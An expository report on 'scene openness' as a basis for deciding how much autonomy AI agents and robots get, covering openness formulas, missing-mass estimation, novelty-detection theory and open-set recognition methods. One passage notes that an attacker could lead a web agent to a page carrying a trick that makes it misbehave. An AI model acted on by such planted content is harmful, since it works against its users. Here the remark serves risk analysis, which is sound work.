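# Scene openness as a criterion for granting AI agents autonomy

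## What scene openness means

Scene openness describes the range of things an artificial agent might encounter in its surroundings and how fully anyone could list them in advance. A fenced factory cell has very little openness, while a city street has a great deal, as does the public internet for a software agent. A natural proposal is to let openness determine how much an agent may do on its own, so that it can act freely in closed surroundings but needs human approval in open ones. This proposal is related to the roboticist Chen Xiaoping's closedness criterion, which ties the dependable use of current AI methods to closed scenes.

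In a fenced cell, a robot arm moves boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. Few things can affect what the arm should do: the box, which comes in a handful of sizes and may be crushed or torn; the conveyor; the pallet; and the door in the fence, which cuts the power when somebody opens it. An engineer could list nearly all of them in an afternoon.

If a robot does the same job without a fence, in a warehouse where people also work, the list of things it may encounter has to include pedestrians, forklifts, a dropped glove, a wet patch, loose packing film, another firm's robot and a visitor who does not know the traffic rules. The list is long, but managers have some control over what enters the building and can add to the list as they learn. Robots already do well in parts of such places. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which empty trailers and shipping containers, had unloaded 50 million boxes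 by December 2026, and according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026), the fleet now handles about 800,000 cases a week. Their job is surely easier because a trailer holds little besides boxes.

A scene is open when nobody can list in advance everything in it that might affect the task. A robot carrying a box from the front door to the back bedroom of a stranger's home may encounter a toddler, a dog asleep on the stairs, an oxygen hose running from a machine to an armchair, or a door that must stay shut because of a pet. The next home will add to the list, and the same home may add to it tomorrow. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, call households "inherently open-world" and formalize the idea. The robot has a model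 of the objects it knows, their properties and the effects of its actions. The true model of the house, which nobody has, may contain objects, properties and effects that the robot's model lacks. A conventional planner searches only the robot's model, so it can produce a plan that is correct according to that model but fails in the house.

### Entities, types and lists

An *entity* is anything an agent may meet that can affect what it should do: an object, a person, an event, a website, a document or another agent. For the robot with the box, a wet stain on the floor is an entity, but a stain on the ceiling is not. The *scene* is the agent's surroundings, including all the entities it may meet there. A scene is *closed* if somebody can list all its entity types beforehand and *open* if nobody can.

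A scene is open because it can contain new types of entity, not just new instances of known types, such as a box the robot has never seen. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) uses chess to illustrate the difference. An unfamiliar bishop move is a new instance of a known type, whereas a new piece with its own rules would be a new type, which the game's designers never had to plan for. A *novel entity* is one whose type is absent from the system's training, testing or specification. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a paper on agents that learn to recover from surprises, writes this condition as E′ ∩ E = ∅, meaning that the set of novel entities E′ shares no members with the set of known entities E. The robots in *π0.5* (2025) consistently succeeded at tidying kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were not in their training data. This is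 good evidence that they can handle unfamiliar plates and drawers, but weaker evidence that they can handle new types of object.

It seems best to count two entities as the same type only if the agent should treat them alike. Otherwise, catch-all types would make every scene closed and the notion of openness empty. *Designing Agents*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook of artificial intelligence, points out that a designer can simplify a driverless car's world until everything in it is a road, another car or "something to be avoided". These categories cover everything, but the last one could include a plastic bag, a child and a police officer waving traffic through a red light, which call for different responses.

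On that reading, openness depends on the job as well as the place. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) makes a similar point about agents in general, arguing that two agents with different senses and possible actions face different task environments even in identical physical surroundings. The stranger's home is nearly closed for a vacuum cleaner that turns round whenever it bumps into something, but a robot that cooks there has to handle far more situations. A home therefore can't be labelled "open" without specifying what the agent does there, and designers can close a scene by narrowing the agent's task.

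People can also rearrange the scene. In Agre and Horswill's example, hospital staff can't see whether a surface is sterile, so they keep whole rooms and sets of instruments clean by routine, and would go on washing their hands even in a week without patients. A robot's fence also keeps the scene closed only as long as somebody maintains it.

A closed scene is attractive because a designer can check the agent against everything on the list before switching it on. *Designing Agents* mentions proofs that an agent will reach its goal or avoid situations that are bad for it, but warns that "the proof is only as good as the model." In an open scene, no amount of effort will complete the model. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. You need oars and rowlocks, unbroken and of matching size, and however many such conditions you write down, somebody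 will think of another.

"Scene" and "openness" have other meanings in the literature. In research on automated driving, a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings at one moment. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses this definition, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the standard ISO 21448 now includes it. A snapshot leaves out what might appear next, which is what scene openness is about in this report. In research on groups of agents, "openness" means that agents or tasks come and go during operation, or that the agents' own goals and abilities change, as *PLATO* (2026) explains. Vision scientists use "openness" to describe spatial layout. In the model that *Category systems for real-world scenes* describes, a beach is high in openness and a forest is low.

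### Four properties that are not openness

Most open scenes are also complicated, changeable and hard to observe, and include someone with bad intentions. People can easily blame openness for difficulties that come from one of these other features.

Complexity depends on how many known parts there are and how many ways they can combine. The strategy game StarCraft is an extreme case. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an estimate of 10^1685 possible states, yet the dataset in *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) has only 115 types of unit.

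*Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, calls a scene *dynamic* if it changes while the agent is still deciding what to do. The fenced cell is dynamic because the conveyor keeps running. The boxes arrive in no particular order, but the conveyor carries only boxes.

Partial visibility means that the agent cannot see the whole state of its surroundings. Alex's Notes, written by another reader of Russell and Norvig, give the example of solitaire, where the player knows all the rules but cannot see all the cards. Solitaire is still closed, because each hidden card must be one of 52. A new computer game may show the whole map without indicating what the buttons do. That game is also closed in the sense used here, because its programmers could print out everything it contains. A scene is open only if nobody could list its contents, regardless of what a particular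 player knows.

Scene openness and hostility are separate properties. A chess opponent is hostile but can act only through the chess pieces, so the scene is closed. A stranger's home is open even when nobody in it is hostile, because it is full of surprises that nobody planned. Hostility is much worse in an open scene, where an adversary can look for something that nobody listed in advance.

StarCraft has all four properties. It runs in real time, a "fog of war" hides unexplored ground, and the opponent is trying to win. It is still a closed scene, and DeepMind's AlphaStar program beat two top players at it in December 2018. Each property has its own remedies, such as more computation, faster reactions, better sensors and memory, or reasoning about what an opponent will do, but none of these adds a missing type to a list. The usual textbook classifications of environments don't single out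 openness either. *Agent Design Space*, from Poole and Mackworth's book, sets out ten dimensions of complexity. Uncertain sensing and the presence of other agents, including adversaries, are separate dimensions, but openness is not one of them.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, defines a concept closer to scene openness. It uses *work openness* to mean the extent to which the objects, information, interfaces and rules relevant to a task are specified beforehand or must be discovered and interpreted by the agent during the work. In the least open tasks, the agent answers a question about a supplied passage. In more open tasks, it must navigate websites for information or work out which files in a workspace are relevant. In still more open tasks, it must find out what it has permission to do. In one banking test, for example, the agent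 must retrieve the bank's policy and inspect a customer's card to learn that a security hold prevents it from unlocking the card and that it should offer to refer the case to the security team.

Work openness covers more than scene openness does. It takes in rules and interfaces, and it also counts plain searching. An agent that hunts through ten thousand spreadsheets for the right one has high work openness, although "spreadsheet" may be the only type of entity it ever meets; in the terms above, that is partial visibility. The survey is still useful on what openness demands of an agent. As it rises, according to Xu and colleagues, the agent must decide for itself whether to act or to gather more information, which sources count as evidence, and which permissions apply. In a fully specified task a person has settled most of this in advance. (Xu and colleagues treat the question of when the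 agent's responsibility ends as a separate dimension, work persistence, so a long job need not be an open one.)

### Gate, cap or trigger

*Autonomy* here means the range of actions an agent is permitted to take without a human approving each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, even when its capabilities and surroundings are fixed. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step therefore has less autonomy than a modest one that runs calculations in the background all day. A proposal to tie autonomy to surroundings has to assume that developers have something like this choice, because if surroundings already dictated autonomy, there would be nothing to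 make rules about.

A *gate* is a rule that permits a given degree of autonomy only if a stated condition holds. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe one that their employer, ExxonMobil, developed for its own AI agents. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of permission. If it is not, they consider lower levels, down to one at which the agent acts only when a person calls on it. If even that is too risky, the application needs a redesign. The framework has five levels, and the choice among them depends heavily on whether people can undo the agent's actions, as they can with a coding agent's changes to a software repository but not with commands to an industrial chemical process.

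That scheme does not use openness as its condition, but it could, and the resulting rule might be strict or mild. A *strict gate* allows no unsupervised action in open scenes. The robot may work alone in the cell, but in the stranger's home somebody must approve each move. The gate makes a closed scene necessary for autonomy but rightly not sufficient, because a closed scene can still be deadly, as the controls of a chemical plant could be. The objection to the strict gate is that it would require supervision where people live and where most of the useful work is. It would also treat a program that reads a web page exactly like one that empties a bank account.

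A *graded cap* lowers autonomy as openness rises. The warehouse robot might move boxes freely along marked aisles but ask before leaving the aisles. Driving automation already has a version of this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) notes that the levels of driving automation differ partly in how bounded the environment is. The stated conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate are called its operational design domain. A cap needs a measure of openness, such as one based on the probability that the next entity will be of a type not seen so far. People would trust the number, so a bad measure would do real damage. The cap also needs a defensible way to turn the measure into permissions.

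In the mildest version, an open scene is a *trigger* for further checks and does not itself rule anything out. Before the robot enters the home, its makers might have to test it among objects they did not choose, or show that it stops safely when it cannot interpret a situation. This requirement is hard to object to, but makers could easily satisfy it with paperwork.

Different evidence bears on each version. A good record of unsupervised work in open scenes would count heavily against the strict gate. The cap would be hard to justify if accidents did not rise with openness after controlling for speed, stakes and other factors. A trigger could still be justified in both cases, as long as openness predicts some failures that other measures miss.

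### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the robot in the stranger's home damages the oxygen hose. Perhaps oxygen hoses were on no list of entities because nobody who built, trained or tested the robot had thought of them, and it drove over this one as though it were floor. Perhaps hoses were on the list, but the robot failed to recognise this one and took it for a stripe in the carpet. Or perhaps it recognised the hose but handled it badly, deciding to push it aside and pulling it out of the machine.

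Only the missing entry directly concerns openness. The other two failures are also common in closed scenes. The arm in the cell may mistake a crushed box for a sound one, or identify a box correctly and grip it too hard, and no addition to the list would prevent either. Better sensors and more training examples help with recognition, and better planning and control help with handling. Omissions can occur in a closed scene too, but a more careful engineer would have caught them, whereas even the most careful engineer will leave something out in an open scene.

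Openness contributes indirectly to the other failures because open scenes are usually complex. With ten types, there are 45 pairs that a system might confuse, and with a hundred there are 4,950. Each type also needs its own correct handling. These difficulties come from complexity, since they grow with the length of the list whether or not anyone can complete it.

Sorting real accidents into these kinds is difficult. *Designing Agents* describes a robot that paints car parts. It would not detect a different sort of part on the line, and would have no way to handle it if it did. Likewise, a recognition system that can only choose from known labels will give one of them to an unlisted object, and the robot's log will show an ordinary misidentification. An investigator has to check the training data, the test records and the specification to find out whether the object's type was on the list.

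## Measuring openness in theory

A graded cap on autonomy requires a number for how open a scene is. Researchers have tried to calculate one by comparing the types a system has learned with the types it will face, or by estimating how often something new will turn up. Comparing types is better known, but estimating frequency is much more useful for deciding what an agent may do alone.

### Counting types

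The counting formula comes from machine vision, where almost all tests of recognition software used to include only the classes (types) that the software had trained on. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, wanted to describe how far a more realistic test departs from this. They count the training classes, the target classes that the system has to identify, and the testing classes that it encounters in use:

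openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + testing classes))

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned ten types of object, has to identify all ten, and will encounter thirty types in total. The fraction is 20/40, or 0.5, and its square root is about 0.71, so openness is about 0.29. If the robot had trained on all thirty types and had to identify them all, openness would be 0. Scheirer and colleagues included the square root only so that openness would rise gradually instead of quickly approaching 1 at moderate numbers of classes.

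Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, found a case where the formula breaks down. A system trains on 10 classes, has to identify 3 of them, and encounters 15. Its openness is then −0.05, which would make it less open than a completely closed problem, even though five of the fifteen classes are new. Geng and colleagues argue that openness should depend only on what the system has learned and what it will meet, so they replace the target classes with the training classes:

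openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + testing classes))

This gives 0.11 in their example. The warehouse robot still scores 0.29, because its target and training classes are the same. Dhifli and Diallo (2015), in *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, instead divide the number of unseen classes by the total number of classes, which gives the same robot 0.67. A rule that banned unsupervised work above 0.5 would therefore allow or forbid this robot to work unsupervised depending on which formula the regulator chose.

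The counts also leave out most of what matters for safety. The twenty new types might appear once in ten years or every hour, and they might all be kinds of packing tape or include a child. Every version of the formula also needs the total number of types the system will encounter. Experimenters know this total because they chose the test, but nobody knows it in an open scene. If the warehouse robot will meet 300 types, its openness is 0.75, and if it will meet 3,000, its openness is 0.92. Scheirer and colleagues expect almost any unconstrained real-world problem to approach 100 percent, so a kitchen and a motorway would get nearly the same score.

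This has already caused difficulties for engineers. One recognition method's designers recommended setting one of its rejection thresholds at half the problem's openness, but Geng and Chen (2018) object in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition* that the openness "usually also is unknown".

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of the recognition system itself. It represents each object as a point whose coordinates are the object's measurements. The space far from all the training examples is *open space*. A classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary will label everything on one side "dog", however little it resembles the training dogs. The paper's illustration shows a raccoon on that side.

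*Open space risk* is the share of the region labelled as known that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises a known class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples.

With a single measurement, the integrals are just lengths. Suppose the boxes in a robot's training data were between 20 and 60 cm tall, and every other height counts as open space. A classifier that accepts anything from 10 to 210 cm as a box has an open space risk of 160/200, or 0.8. Narrowing the range to 15–65 cm reduces the risk to 0.2, and narrowing it to 25–55 cm reduces it to zero. But the narrowest classifier rejects some of the boxes it trained on. Scheirer and colleagues therefore choose the classifier that minimises R_O + λR_E, where R_E is the ordinary error on the training data and λ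 sets its weight. For a working robot, choosing λ means deciding how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision.

Open space risk measures volume, not the probability of error, and a large volume of possible measurements may contain no real objects. The risk also changes if an engineer describes the boxes by the logarithm of their height instead of the height itself. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that a more precise version would need further assumptions, because nobody knows how common the unknown classes are.

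### Estimating the chance of something new

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next entity will be of a type not seen so far. The standard way to estimate it is the Good–Turing estimator, which McAllester and Ortiz date to the 1940s. It divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of encounters. If a robot has had 10,000 encounters and 25 types appeared only once, the estimate is 25/10,000, or 0.25%. At 1,000 encounters a day, the robot should expect to meet about 2.5 entities of new types a day.

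The robot's past encounters provide an estimate of the chance that the next entity will be novel. Suppose the robot has one more encounter, making 10,001. The last entity is novel exactly when its type appears nowhere else in the record. If the order of the encounters carries no information, each is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last entity is novel equals the expected share of encounters whose type appears only once in the whole record. This argument doesn't use the total number of types, so the estimate works in scenes whose types nobody could list, where the counting formula fails.

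In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turn the estimate into a test with a guarantee. They add one to the numerator and denominator, which gives 26/10,001, or 0.26%. An operator chooses a tolerance, say 1%, and treats the next entity as a known type if the figure is at or below it. The probability that the operator treats the entity as known when it is actually novel, counted over all encounters, is then at most 1%. The proof requires only that the encounters be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Xie and colleagues also prove that no valid, non-random test can give a smaller figure if it uses only the numbers of types seen once, twice and so on.

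This is close to a ready-made gate, but the guarantee is an average over all the records the operator might have collected and may not hold for the one it did collect. The paper also describes a model scene in which the 101st label has a 50% chance of being new. For that label, a method that ignores new types includes the right answer at most 50% of the time, even if it was designed to do so 90% of the time.

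### How sure the estimate is

McAllester and Schapire note in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Good–Turing estimates are nearly unbiased, so their average is close to the true value, but a single estimate can be far off. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimator's expected squared error after n encounters is a little over 0.6/n in the worst case. For 10,000 encounters, that worst case is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, three times the estimate itself. No other estimator can reduce the worst-case error below 0.5 points.

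Anyone granting autonomy will want an upper bound. The inequalities in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ Good–Turing estimate + 2.42 × √(ln(2/δ) / n)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the added term after 10,000 encounters is 4.6 percentage points and the bound is 4.9%, or 49 novel entities a day instead of 2.5. Reducing the added term to 0.1 points would take nearly 22 million encounters, which is about 59 years for one robot or seven months for a fleet of a hundred.

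The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution of types. An easier way to get a tighter bound is to freeze the list of known types and then check it against fresh encounters. Each new entity is either on the list or not, so estimating the rate of unlisted types is like estimating the bias of a coin. If 25 of 10,000 fresh encounters involve unlisted types, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.35%.

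If none of the encounters involves a novel entity, the *rule of three* applies. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no novel entity in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which for 10,000 encounters is 0.03%, or about one novel entity every three days. A regulator who wants evidence that a scene is nearly closed should ask for this kind of test. People must inspect the encounters directly, because the robot may have logged an unlisted object under a familiar label.

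The rule of three also works for a single type named in advance. If the robot has had 10,000 encounters without an oxygen hose, hoses probably make up less than 0.03% of what it meets. The conclusion is less clear if someone picks the type only after noticing that it is absent. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) corrects for this selection and obtains intervals that do not widen as the number of possible types grows. Even if each absent type is rare, though, together they may make up a large share of what the robot meets.

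### Heavy tails

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, has argued that many of the surprises in driving may come from an enormous number of kinds, each very rare. If so, finding and fixing them one at a time would barely reduce the rate at which new ones appear. Statisticians call a distribution with so many rare kinds of events *heavy-tailed*.

On two hypothetical streets, a car meets one unlisted entity in every 1,000 encounters. Elm Street has ten unlisted types, each with a probability of one in 10,000 per encounter. Oak Street has 10,000 unlisted types, each with a probability of one in 10 million. After 100,000 encounters, the car has had about 100 surprises on each street. Those on Elm Street all came from the same ten types, so once engineers have dealt with these, the surprises practically stop. On Oak Street nearly every surprise was a different type, so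 dealing with all of the types seen so far reduces the rate of surprises by only about 1%.

The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes these cases. On Elm Street almost no type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. On Oak Street about 99 types have appeared exactly once in 100,000 encounters, so the estimate is 0.1%, which is correct.

This estimate does not directly show how quickly the chance of meeting a new type will fall. Xie and colleagues describe a model, the Dirichlet process, in which that chance after n encounters is θ/(θ + n). With θ at about 25, this matches the robot's 0.25% after 10,000 encounters, and another 10,000 would halve it. In a heavier-tailed scene, where the number of types seen grows in proportion to n^0.8, the chance shrinks only in proportion to n^−0.2, so halving it would take 32 times as many encounters, or 320,000 in total. The number of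 types seen exactly twice helps distinguish the two cases. Alongside 25 types seen once, we should expect about 12 seen twice in the Dirichlet model but only two or three in the heavier-tailed scene.

Missing-mass estimates are less useful for very rare dangers. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator's ratio to the true missing mass approaches one for every distribution as data accumulate. When a Good–Turing estimate is zero, the true probability might be one in a million or one in ten million. That difference matters if the unlisted entity is likely to kill somebody, and telling the two apart requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

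### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that encounters are like independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020) warn in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* that data from several sources often aren't independent, and that even a small mismatch between training and use can badly degrade recognition. For example, a household robot may pass the same oxygen machine forty times in one home. The machine then no longer counts as a type seen only once, which makes the estimate too low for the next home.

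Counting homes would be better. If 100 homes contained 30 types that each turned up in only one home, the next home should add about 0.3 new types. This assumes the homes are exchangeable, which is more plausible than assuming the encounters are, unless the first 100 homes belonged to the company's employees.

The scene must also stay the same. A street with no electric scooters one year may be full of them the next, and nobody could tell this from the first year's records. An operator can repeat the frozen-list test every few months, so permission based on missing mass should expire unless somebody renews the evidence.

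An adversary causes a more serious problem. Suppose that one web page in 100,000 contains an unlisted trick that makes an agent misbehave. If an attacker can send the agent a link to that page, the probability that the agent encounters the trick is close to one. Frequencies from ordinary use don't predict this, because an attacker has every reason to depart from ordinary use. Missing mass is therefore a reasonable tool for a warehouse but a poor basis for giving a software agent autonomy on the internet.

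### Who decides what counts as a type

Suppose 3,000 of the robot's 10,000 encounters were with vehicles, which its makers had treated as one type. If they relabel the vehicles by make and model and find that 150 models appeared exactly once, the number of one-off types rises from 25 to 175, and the estimated missing mass rises from 0.25% to 1.75%. The robot should apparently expect 17.5 novel entities a day instead of 2.5, although the scene has not changed. If the makers instead put the 25 original one-off types into a single category called "other obstacle", the estimate would fall to zero.

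The mathematics doesn't determine which labels are right. The test that Xie and colleagues propose uses labels only to check whether two observations have the same one, so its guarantee is valid for any division into types fixed in advance, but what it guarantees depends on the division. The earlier principle, that two entities belong to the same type only if the agent should treat them alike, helps in choosing one. A robot that plugs in charging cables has to distinguish between makes of vehicle, but one that only gives way to vehicles doesn't. Both need a separate type for a fire engine with its siren on. People will still disagree about many cases, and a company seeking permission to operate has an incentive to choose coarse labels, so somebody else should probably fix the labels before the data are collected.

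*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces types with distances. It studies the probability that the next observation will lie farther than a chosen distance from every previous one. This probability is estimated by the share of observations with no neighbour within that distance, which becomes the ordinary Good–Turing estimate when the observations fall into discrete types. This removes the need for labels, but someone has to choose the distance and decide how to measure it. For example, an oxygen hose and a stripe in the carpet may look similar in a camera image, but a robot should treat them very differently.

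Missing mass also gives a novel dropped glove the same weight as a novel crawling baby. An operator could instead count only the types that might lead to an injury if the robot mishandled them. If two of the 25 one-off types qualify, the estimate is 0.02%, or one dangerous novelty every five days. This estimate is more relevant to safety than the overall figure, but it rests on two observations. If the robot met two such entities in 10,000 fresh encounters, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about 0.06%, three times the estimate.

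### What theory proves about detecting novelty

Surprises would matter less if an agent could always tell when it had met one, because it could then stop or ask for help. But it has to learn this from examples of known things only. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when it is possible in principle. They count it as learnable for a given family of worlds if a single algorithm, given enough examples of known types, gets as close as you like to the best available detector in every world in that family.

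Out-of-distribution detection can't be learned if the family includes all possible worlds. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, traces this failure to overlap between known and novel inputs. Suppose a robot's camera shows a thin grey line that could be either a familiar carpet stripe or a novel hose. The best response depends on how common hoses are, and the robot can't learn that from training data without any hoses.

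Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, when no input could be both known and novel. Their theorem covers sets of classifiers that have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) but can accept an unlimited number of inputs as known. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, which could contain more known things or something new.

There are positive results too. When known and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs and the set of classifiers is rich enough. Digital images are technically finite in number, but there are so many that this result has little practical use. If there are finitely many candidate distributions of known data, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a single classifier can do nearly as well as possible on the known data and on every kind of novelty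 allowed alongside it. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, require only that an algorithm eventually stop with a good detector, even if nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. They show that a lack of overlap between known and novel inputs still doesn't guarantee that such an algorithm exists, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. One does exist if known and novel inputs are always more than some fixed distance apart. It can accept any input within that distance of a training example, since no novel input can be that close, and reject the rest. This algorithm never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more examples. If the known inputs also fit within a region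 of limited size, designers can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance.

Whether such a gap exists depends on the sensors and on what the software extracts from their data. A depth camera might separate the hose from the stripe where an ordinary camera could not. The theorems give a designer a condition to aim for, but the designer still has to show that the gap exists for entities nobody has thought of, which seems very hard in an open scene.

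Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, provide a guarantee with actual numbers. They start with a clean data set that contains only known types and an unlabelled one in which a share α of the items is novel. A separate program gives every item an anomaly score. If F_0, F_a and F_m are the proportions of known, novel and mixed items that score below a given value, then

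F_m = (1 − α)F_0 + αF_a

The two data sets provide estimates of F_m and F_0, so anyone who knows α can solve for F_a, the distribution of novel items' scores, without identifying any novel items. The method then sets the alarm threshold so that, for example, only 5% of novel items should score below it.

Solving for F_a requires dividing by α, the share of items that are novel. This magnifies any sampling error, by a factor of 400 when α is 0.25%. The number of examples the theorem requires therefore grows roughly as 1/α². For 95% confidence that the detection rate will fall no more than five points short of its target, each data set needs about 315,000 examples if 10% of items are novel and about 558 million if 0.25% are. One robot would take more than 1,500 years to collect the larger set. So the guarantee is hardest to obtain in nearly closed scenes, where novelty is rare.

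The theorem requires far more data than the method seems to need in practice. In a simulation with 1% novel items and a detection target of 98%, the method caught 93% on average with 10,000 examples in each set. The theorem would have required 6.4 million to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached. The guarantee needs only an upper bound on α, which a frozen-list test could provide. But a loose bound raises the false alarm rate, which rose by 1 to 34 points when Liu and colleagues overestimated α by up to one percentage point.

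The guarantee also assumes that future novel items will come from the same distribution as those in the contaminated data set, and Liu and colleagues say it is unsuitable where an adversary chooses them. Even when the guarantee holds, some novel items go undetected. A robot that meets 2.5 novel entities a day and catches 90% of them will miss about one every four days. If a single miss could be disastrous, Liu and colleagues see little choice but to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

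## Experiments on recognising the unknown

A strict gate would be harder to justify if robots reliably noticed novel entities. The theorems above give conditions under which a system could learn to do this, but only experiments can show how well real systems do it. In most experiments, researchers train software to recognise some types of object in photographs, then test it on a mix of those types and others. In this task, called *open-set recognition*, the software has to classify the known types correctly and reject everything else.

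### Why a classifier always finds an answer

An ordinary image classifier gives each type it has learned a raw score, or *logit*. It then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P(type j) = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all known types)

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to recognise boxes, pallets and people, and its camera picks up a dog. If the raw scores for those three classes are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 67% for a box, 24% for a pallet and 9% for a person. The probabilities always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Softmax also discards how high the scores are overall, because it uses only the differences between them. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would produce the same probabilities, although they suggest a much better match.

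*Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) describes the "over-occupied space" problem, in which a classifier's known types leave no space for unknown ones. The classifier in the previous section had this problem when it labelled a raccoon "dog".

An engineer could reject any answer below a minimum probability. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) found that this helps a little. It does not stop "fooling images", which look like nothing in particular to a person but are labelled by a network with near certainty. The engineer could also add a type called "other" and train it on miscellaneous objects, but this covers only things that somebody thought to include.

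### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's alternative, OpenMax, checks whether an input's full set of scores fits the normal pattern for the type it seems to belong to. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually produces high scores for other sharks and large fish too, and low scores for baseballs. An unknown object may get a high score for "hammerhead" without the rest of that pattern.

To set up the method, an engineer averages the network's patterns of scores for each type, using only the training images it classified correctly. The engineer measures how far each of these images' patterns lies from the average for its type, then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest). The fitted curve gives the probability that an input at a given distance is too far from the average to belong to the type.

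For each new image, OpenMax then does the following:

1. It ranks the known types by raw score and selects the top few (ten worked well).
2. For each of these, it measures the distance between the image's pattern and the type's average, and reads the probability of an outlier from the curve.
3. It reduces the type's score in proportion to that probability, with smaller reductions further down the ranking.
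4. It gives the total it has removed to a new type, "unknown".
5. It applies softmax to all the scores, including the new one. It rejects the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an object gets raw scores of 6 for a box, 2 for a pallet and 1 for a person. Softmax would give "box" a probability of 98%. If the curve gives a 90% probability that the pattern is an outlier for boxes, the box score falls to 0.6 and "unknown" gets the other 5.4, ignoring the smaller adjustments to the other types. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 95%.

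Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network trained to recognise 1,000 types of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their 80,000 test images included 15,000 of unfamiliar types and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, so its advantage on ordinary unfamiliar objects was probably smaller than these totals suggest. It also tended to accept unfamiliar types that closely resembled known ones, such as a new species of shark.

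### Thresholding the largest raw score

A much simpler method uses no curves and compares the largest raw score with a threshold. Softmax gives the same probabilities to the dog, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, as to an object with scores of 12, 11 and 10. With a threshold of 5, the simpler method rejects the dog and accepts the other object.

Two measures are useful for comparing such methods. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen novel image a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working robot needs one to decide what to flag as novel. That threshold determines the *false-alarm rate*, the share of known entities that the detector wrongly flags. Researchers often report FPR@95, the false-alarm rate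 when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of novel images. In some papers, FPR@95 instead means the share of novel images that the system misses when it accepts 95% of known ones.

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that a well-trained ordinary classifier could beat specialised methods at recognising unknown types. The team first compared three methods on standard image collections of digits, house numbers, animals, vehicles and other objects, holding back some types as unknowns. Across methods and collections, accuracy on the known types correlated at 0.95 with AUROC on the unknown ones. The team then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied images and other standard techniques. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known types and 180 unknown, this raised its AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7%. Switching from softmax probabilities to the largest raw score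 added only 0.3 points. The specialised methods of the time had reached 78% to 79%.

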